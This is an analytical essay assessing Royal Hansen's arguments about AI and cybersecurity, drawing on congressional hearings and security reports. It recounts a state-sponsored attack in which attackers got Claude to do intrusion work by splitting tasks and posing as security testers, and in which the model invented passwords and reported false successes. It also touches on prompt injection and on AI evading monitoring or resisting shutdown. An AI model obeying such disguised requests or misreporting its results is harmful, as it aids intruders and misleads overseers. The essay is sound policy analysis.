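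Newer models have quickly improved at patching software flaws. Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, announced on September 2, 2026, scored 47.2% on CWE-Bench, a patching test, according to *Google’s Gemini 3.8 Flash is built for agents* (Plumb, 2026). About a month later, Gemini 4 Argon scored 68% on what appears to be the same test, according to *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026). Argon also found a critical flaw in hospital software that earlier leading models had missed, although Google did not say whether anyone had fixed it.

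On October 29, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 88.2% on another security test, SEC-bench Pro, according to *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* (Kovacs, 2026). Google released it first to vetted defenders, as it had with Argon. An attacker could use the same skill to find and exploit flaws.

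## What has he argued about AI risk, and how well do the arguments hold up?

Hansen's message about AI has changed little since 2023. He accepts that attackers will use AI but argues that defenders can gain more, as long as they adopt it quickly and keep up ordinary security. Later evidence supports the need for both, but it is much less clear that defenders are gaining the advantage.

### From caution at Yale to three worries

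At Yale on November 2, 2023, Hansen warned against developing AI hastily, Yale Daily News reported. He said society was moving its basic structures onto computers, so everyone who supplied the software had to make it safe. "The mistakes here are very different from when I miss a spam message," he told the audience. He had also argued for safeguards that July, according to the description of the Conversations with Bill Kristol episode *Google's Royal Hansen on AI* (2023).

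By March 2025, he was at least as concerned about people using AI too little. He told Brunswick Review that security staff risked becoming like the proverbial cobbler's children, who have no shoes. They might spend their time worrying about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most mental tasks, and never use existing models to do their own jobs faster.

He also worried that companies rushing to build chatbots would neglect "hygiene and maintenance" in their databases and data centres. This is the best supported of his three worries. Jack Cable, who runs the software security company Corridor, told a House subcommittee in June 2026 that attackers generally exploit kinds of flaws that have been known for decades. He said that even Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, was finding buffer overflows, a type of memory error first discovered in 1972 (transcript in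 Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*).

Hansen's remaining worry was that governments would not accept tradeoffs. He wanted the public sector to lead, but he warned that if fear shut down innovation, fewer people would get new medicines and fusion power would make less progress. He did not name a rule that had done this.

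He called weighing such tradeoffs "just risk management", but AI differs from banking in who bears the risk. When a bank manager accepts a risk, the bank will suffer much of any loss. If an AI company releases a model that helps criminals write malware, much of the loss falls on hospitals, schools and other victims that had no say in the release. That is a good reason for governments to set some of the limits.

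### The defender's argument in steps

Hansen made his fullest case on December 17, 2025, before two House subcommittees. The official transcript is the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). He made much the same case to Calcalist in an undated interview, probably from around the end of 2025. He gave the interview during a visit to Israel, and he told Congress that he had been in Tel Aviv that year. He also said that Google's patching agent, CodeMender, was available only inside the company, so the interview predates July 2026, when Google opened the agent to customers.

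Put together, his argument runs as follows:

1. An attacker needs to succeed only once, while a defender has to succeed every time. Hansen calls this the "Defender's Dilemma".
2. AI companies can block some misuse of their models, but attackers can download other models that have no such restrictions.
3. The ability to find a flaw is useful to both sides. Google's Big Sleep finds flaws and CodeMender repairs them, at a scale that human specialists could not match.
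4. There are far more defenders than attackers, so defenders who adopt these tools can gain the advantage.

The argument's first step is too simple. After breaking in, an intruder usually has to explore the network, find something valuable and get it out, and each action gives the defender a chance to notice. Hansen's own story about the bank executive who would not have known how to steal the bank's money depends on this.

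So does the attack that prompted much of the hearing. Logan Graham, who leads the team at Anthropic that tests its models for dangerous abilities, described how a group sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations in September 2025. The group split the work into harmless-looking pieces and told Claude it was doing legitimate security testing. Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the work, which Anthropic estimated would otherwise have taken a team of ten. But it invented passwords and reported successes that had not happened, so people had to check its results. Most of the break-ins failed. Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks, but a few organisations had already lost data.

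This case also shows that the restrictions in the second step are worth having. Because the attackers used an American company's model, the company could investigate, close their accounts and warn their targets. Hansen did not dismiss such measures. He told Calcalist, "I don't rely on blocking forever", which is reasonable if capable models without restrictions are available.

Hansen went too far when he told Representative Josh Brecheen that "AI can help the defender be right all the time". He had been more careful in his written testimony for the same hearing, where he said that perfection had never been possible in cybersecurity. It makes more sense to test the more modest claim that AI can improve a defender's chances.

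### Does a faster patch reach the machine?

Michael Coates, a venture capitalist and former chief information security officer, raised the most serious difficulty at the hearing. He said many organisations already know about their flaws but can't install the fixes quickly enough. He cited Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches, in which attackers first got in through a software flaw in 20% of cases. Organisations had fully repaired only about 54% of the flaws in devices at the edge of their networks, such as the equipment that connects an office to the internet, and the median repair took 32 days. For flaws the US government lists as known to be under attack, the median time to mass exploitation was five days. The two medians cover different sets of flaws, but the gap is large enough to support his point.

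Hansen came closest to answering this with CodeMender, Google's tool for repairing code automatically. He had already told the subcommittees that finding flaws was "only half of the battle", and he predicted in writing that automated repair would be the most significant security advance in many years. When Brecheen asked how to expand AI defences, Hansen said that cheaper coding would make patching easier too.

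That answers only part of Coates's objection, because CodeMender speeds up the writing and testing of a fix, and much of the delay Coates described comes afterwards. Even if an AI agent writes a perfect patch for the software in a hospital scanner, the manufacturer still has to release it, and the hospital has to check that the scanner works with it and find a time to take the machine out of use. If the manufacturer has gone out of business, there may be nobody to release the patch.

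Hansen's better reply was what he called modernisation. When an organisation moves its work to a cloud service, the provider can patch the underlying systems for all its customers at once. Asked what the government's cybersecurity agencies should do first with limited money, Hansen chose modernisation. He wrote in his testimony that the vast majority of successful attacks exploit old systems. Google sells cloud services and would profit from this advice, but Coates's figures also support it.

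Representative Dale Strong raised a risk of this advice, asking whether putting so much sensitive government activity in the cloud created a new, widespread danger. Hansen answered that most flaws of the past decade came from old software that nobody maintained, and that the market was competitive. His answer is a good argument for leaving old systems, but it does not address what happens when a provider that thousands of organisations depend on has a serious flaw.

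### What happened in the following year

At the June 2026 hearing, Cable gave a figure that fits Coates's warning. Only 6% of the 1,500 flaws that Anthropic had found with Mythos and disclosed, or about 90, had been fixed, and Cable concluded that "We won't be able to patch our way out of this." Some of the disclosures may have been recent, so more of the flaws may still be fixed, but they had clearly been found faster than they were repaired.

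Sandra Joyce, who runs Google's threat intelligence group, was more cautious at that hearing than Hansen had been six months earlier. She said attackers "may have the initiative in the short term" while defenders were still using AI to strengthen existing software. Google had found its first evidence that criminals had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit. Like Hansen, she expected defenders to gain the advantage eventually, but her position is easier to support because it allows for a dangerous period first.

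Hansen had allowed for such a period, telling Calcalist that he expected both sides to find more flaws with AI and that organisations with old software would be more exposed. He said less about the flaws that AI adds. Cable reported that 13% of the code changes made by AI agents in data from his company, Corridor, contained a vulnerability, at a time when such agents were producing far more code than people had. He also said that giving an agent the right security instructions at the planning stage cut vulnerabilities by 60% among his customers. Corridor sells this kind of product, so the figure needs independent confirmation, but preventing flaws would avoid the patching delay. Hansen had argued for something similar in 2020, when he wanted developers to build security in from the start.

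Hansen's central claim is about defenders who have the same tools as attackers, and none of these figures tests it. In a fair test, a defending model would search a network for flaws and repair them before an attack, then monitor the network while an attacking model tried to get in. Without such a test, the slow pace of repair weakens his argument but does not refute it.

### "Experimenting with" or "deploying"?

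Hansen told Congress in his written testimony that attackers were "experimenting with" new AI-enabled malware in active operations, but in his spoken statement he said they were "deploying" it. He was describing malware that queries a language model for new code while it runs, which lets it change its behaviour or disguise itself. In March 2025 he had told Brunswick Review that attackers were not yet using AI for any new form of attack.

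Google still used the weaker wording for a related threat in February 2026, when its security editor wrote in *How AI can boost defenders* (Rosenblatt, 2026) that attackers were "experimenting with automating attacks". By September, the stronger wording was justified for automated attacks. That month, Google Threat Intelligence Group published its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) with the subtitle "From Prompting to Autonomy". Google's security consultants at Mandiant reported in *AI risk and resilience* (2026) that various attackers were "deploying or incorporating" AI agents.

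These later findings are mainly about agents that carry out attacks, so they do not show which verb better described the malware in 2025. Hansen called the malware "nascent" in both versions, and attackers can try out an unfinished tool on a real victim. But the spoken version makes the threat sound more established, and it was the one the press reported. LaCasse, in *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*, wrote that attackers were beginning to "deploy" such malware.

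### Who should set the rules?

Representative Seth Magaziner asked the witnesses what regulation would ensure that commercial AI products had adequate guardrails, and whether the country should set a baseline. Hansen pointed to SAIF and CoSAI, which are both voluntary, so his answer did not address whether a baseline should be compulsory. Magaziner was out of time and did not follow up.

Graham asked Congress for more. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, was testing Anthropic's models before release under a voluntary agreement. He wanted Congress to write the centre's role into law and expand its testing. He also supported rules requiring the largest developers to disclose how they assess national security risks. His proposal would give the government its own evidence about what a model can do, while under Hansen's answer it would still rely on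 the companies. But Graham presented the voluntary agreement as an example for future testing to follow, and he did not ask for the government to be able to block a release.

Coates wanted clear national rules because he thought differing state laws could slow defenders. He also wanted suppliers to tell software buyers which AI models a product contains and where those models come from. LaCasse reported that no concrete legislation was under consideration that day.

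Hansen did support one existing law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about threats and was due to expire in January 2026. He also wanted companies to share more within their own industries, through organisations like FS-ISAC, whose software security group he had joined while at Goldman Sachs. He argued that AI would create different risks in healthcare and energy, and that specialists in those fields would understand them better than a model's developers. This is one of his more useful policy ideas, and it draws on his experience in finance.

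After the hearing, Representative James Walkinshaw sent Hansen three written questions about cloud computing. Hansen's answers mostly describe Google's products, including encryption and the company's own security chips. In the passage most relevant to AI risk, he says that Google reviews a model by itself and again as part of a product, because the risks may differ. Google also releases some models privately to collect feedback before making them generally available. Hansen made no recommendations to Congress, but Walkinshaw had not asked him for any. Walkinshaw did ask Graham, who repeated his request for permanent government testing and also recommended export controls on advanced chips.

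Policy has since moved towards Graham's position. On June 2, 2026, President Trump ordered officials to develop a classified way of measuring AI models' cyber abilities and a voluntary system for early government access to advanced models, according to Representative Andy Ogles's opening statement at the June hearing. Google's public position also became more specific. In a 2026 interview with Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Google executive Kent Walker went further than Hansen had in his answer to Magaziner, supporting "light-touch regulation" with standards and testing protocols.

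### American technology as a railroad gauge

Representative Troy Carter asked Hansen why the United States should keep working with its allies on AI security guidance. Hansen recalled a visit to Poland soon after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Trains carrying Ukrainian grain had to stop at the border because the Soviet-era tracks were a different width from Western ones. "We want American technology to be the railroad gauge of the 21st Century," he said, and he said it was a matter of national security that people use American technology "and not others".

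There is a sound security argument for common technology. Hansen told the hearing that Google began changing Chrome's encryption in 2023 to resist future quantum computers, which could break many current codes. Chrome's users around the world could benefit without doing anything.

But any country's manufacturers can build to a railroad gauge, while Hansen was asking other countries to choose American products. CoSAI's open standards fit the comparison better. Allies can agree on how to secure an AI agent without all buying it from the same few companies. If they all buy from those companies, they share the agent's flaws and depend on American policy for continued access.

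### Calls to slow AI down

Four days after the hearing, Fox News asked Hansen about lawmakers' calls to slow AI development. He replied, "It's really… this idea of being responsible as we invest in and develop AI", citing its benefits for energy, healthcare and science. On cybersecurity, he said companies had to keep people safe while helping them learn to use AI. The quotation comes from Fox Business' *Google executive addresses calls to slow AI, highlights security and energy focus*. A copy on the German site finanzen.net gives the date as December 21, 2025.

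The article also says he favoured responsible development "rather than fall behind other countries", but that is the writer's wording, and none of Hansen's quoted remarks mention falling behind. He clearly wanted development to continue. He did not say what evidence would persuade him that a company should delay a model, which matters more than general support for responsibility. His warning at Yale against haste is compatible with his later view, since a company can take more care without the whole industry slowing down, but he has not explained how competing companies would find time to do so.

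### What he means by losing control

In his February 2026 article for Google Cloud, Hansen listed "loss of control" among the main risks of AI. He wrote that a business might lose control of how its processes use AI, which made it "an issue of governance". This is a more ordinary risk than the one the phrase often refers to, which is an AI system acting outside human control, for example by evading monitoring or resisting shutdown.

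At the invented bank, for instance, the mortgage department might connect an assistant to customer records without telling the security team. Another department might then let it approve small loans. The assistant would be doing what its users asked, but nobody would have a full list of its powers or clear responsibility for its mistakes. Hansen proposes governing the whole process, including how the company develops software, launches products and runs its everyday procedures.

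Such governance also helps with the more alarming kind of lost control, since a company can't shut down an agent it doesn't know it has. But it would not be enough if the agent hid its actions or worked around its limits, and Hansen's article is not a response to that problem. By 2026 the problem was a current concern. Kevin Frazier, who interviewed Walker for Lawfare, said an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, had made loss of control "headline news".

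The article's advice on prompt injection was weaker. Hansen again compared managing the risk to defending against SQL injection, more than two months after the NCSC's warning. The same newsletter promoted a podcast on prompt injection and related attacks in which a guest, Kevin Harris, said that skilled attackers beat every known defence 100% of the time. His claim is sweeping, but it is hard to reconcile with treating prompt injection as a familiar problem.

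Hansen's plans for defence involve both meanings of lost control. He described a "semi-autonomous" security operations centre, the office where analysts watch for attacks. AI agents there already sort alerts and hunt for intruders, while people stay involved. He wanted the centre to move towards an "autonomous, self-defending state". An agent able to stop an attack at machine speed could also disconnect a hospital's computers, either by mistake or because an attacker had tricked it, and the faster it acted, the less time people would have to intervene.
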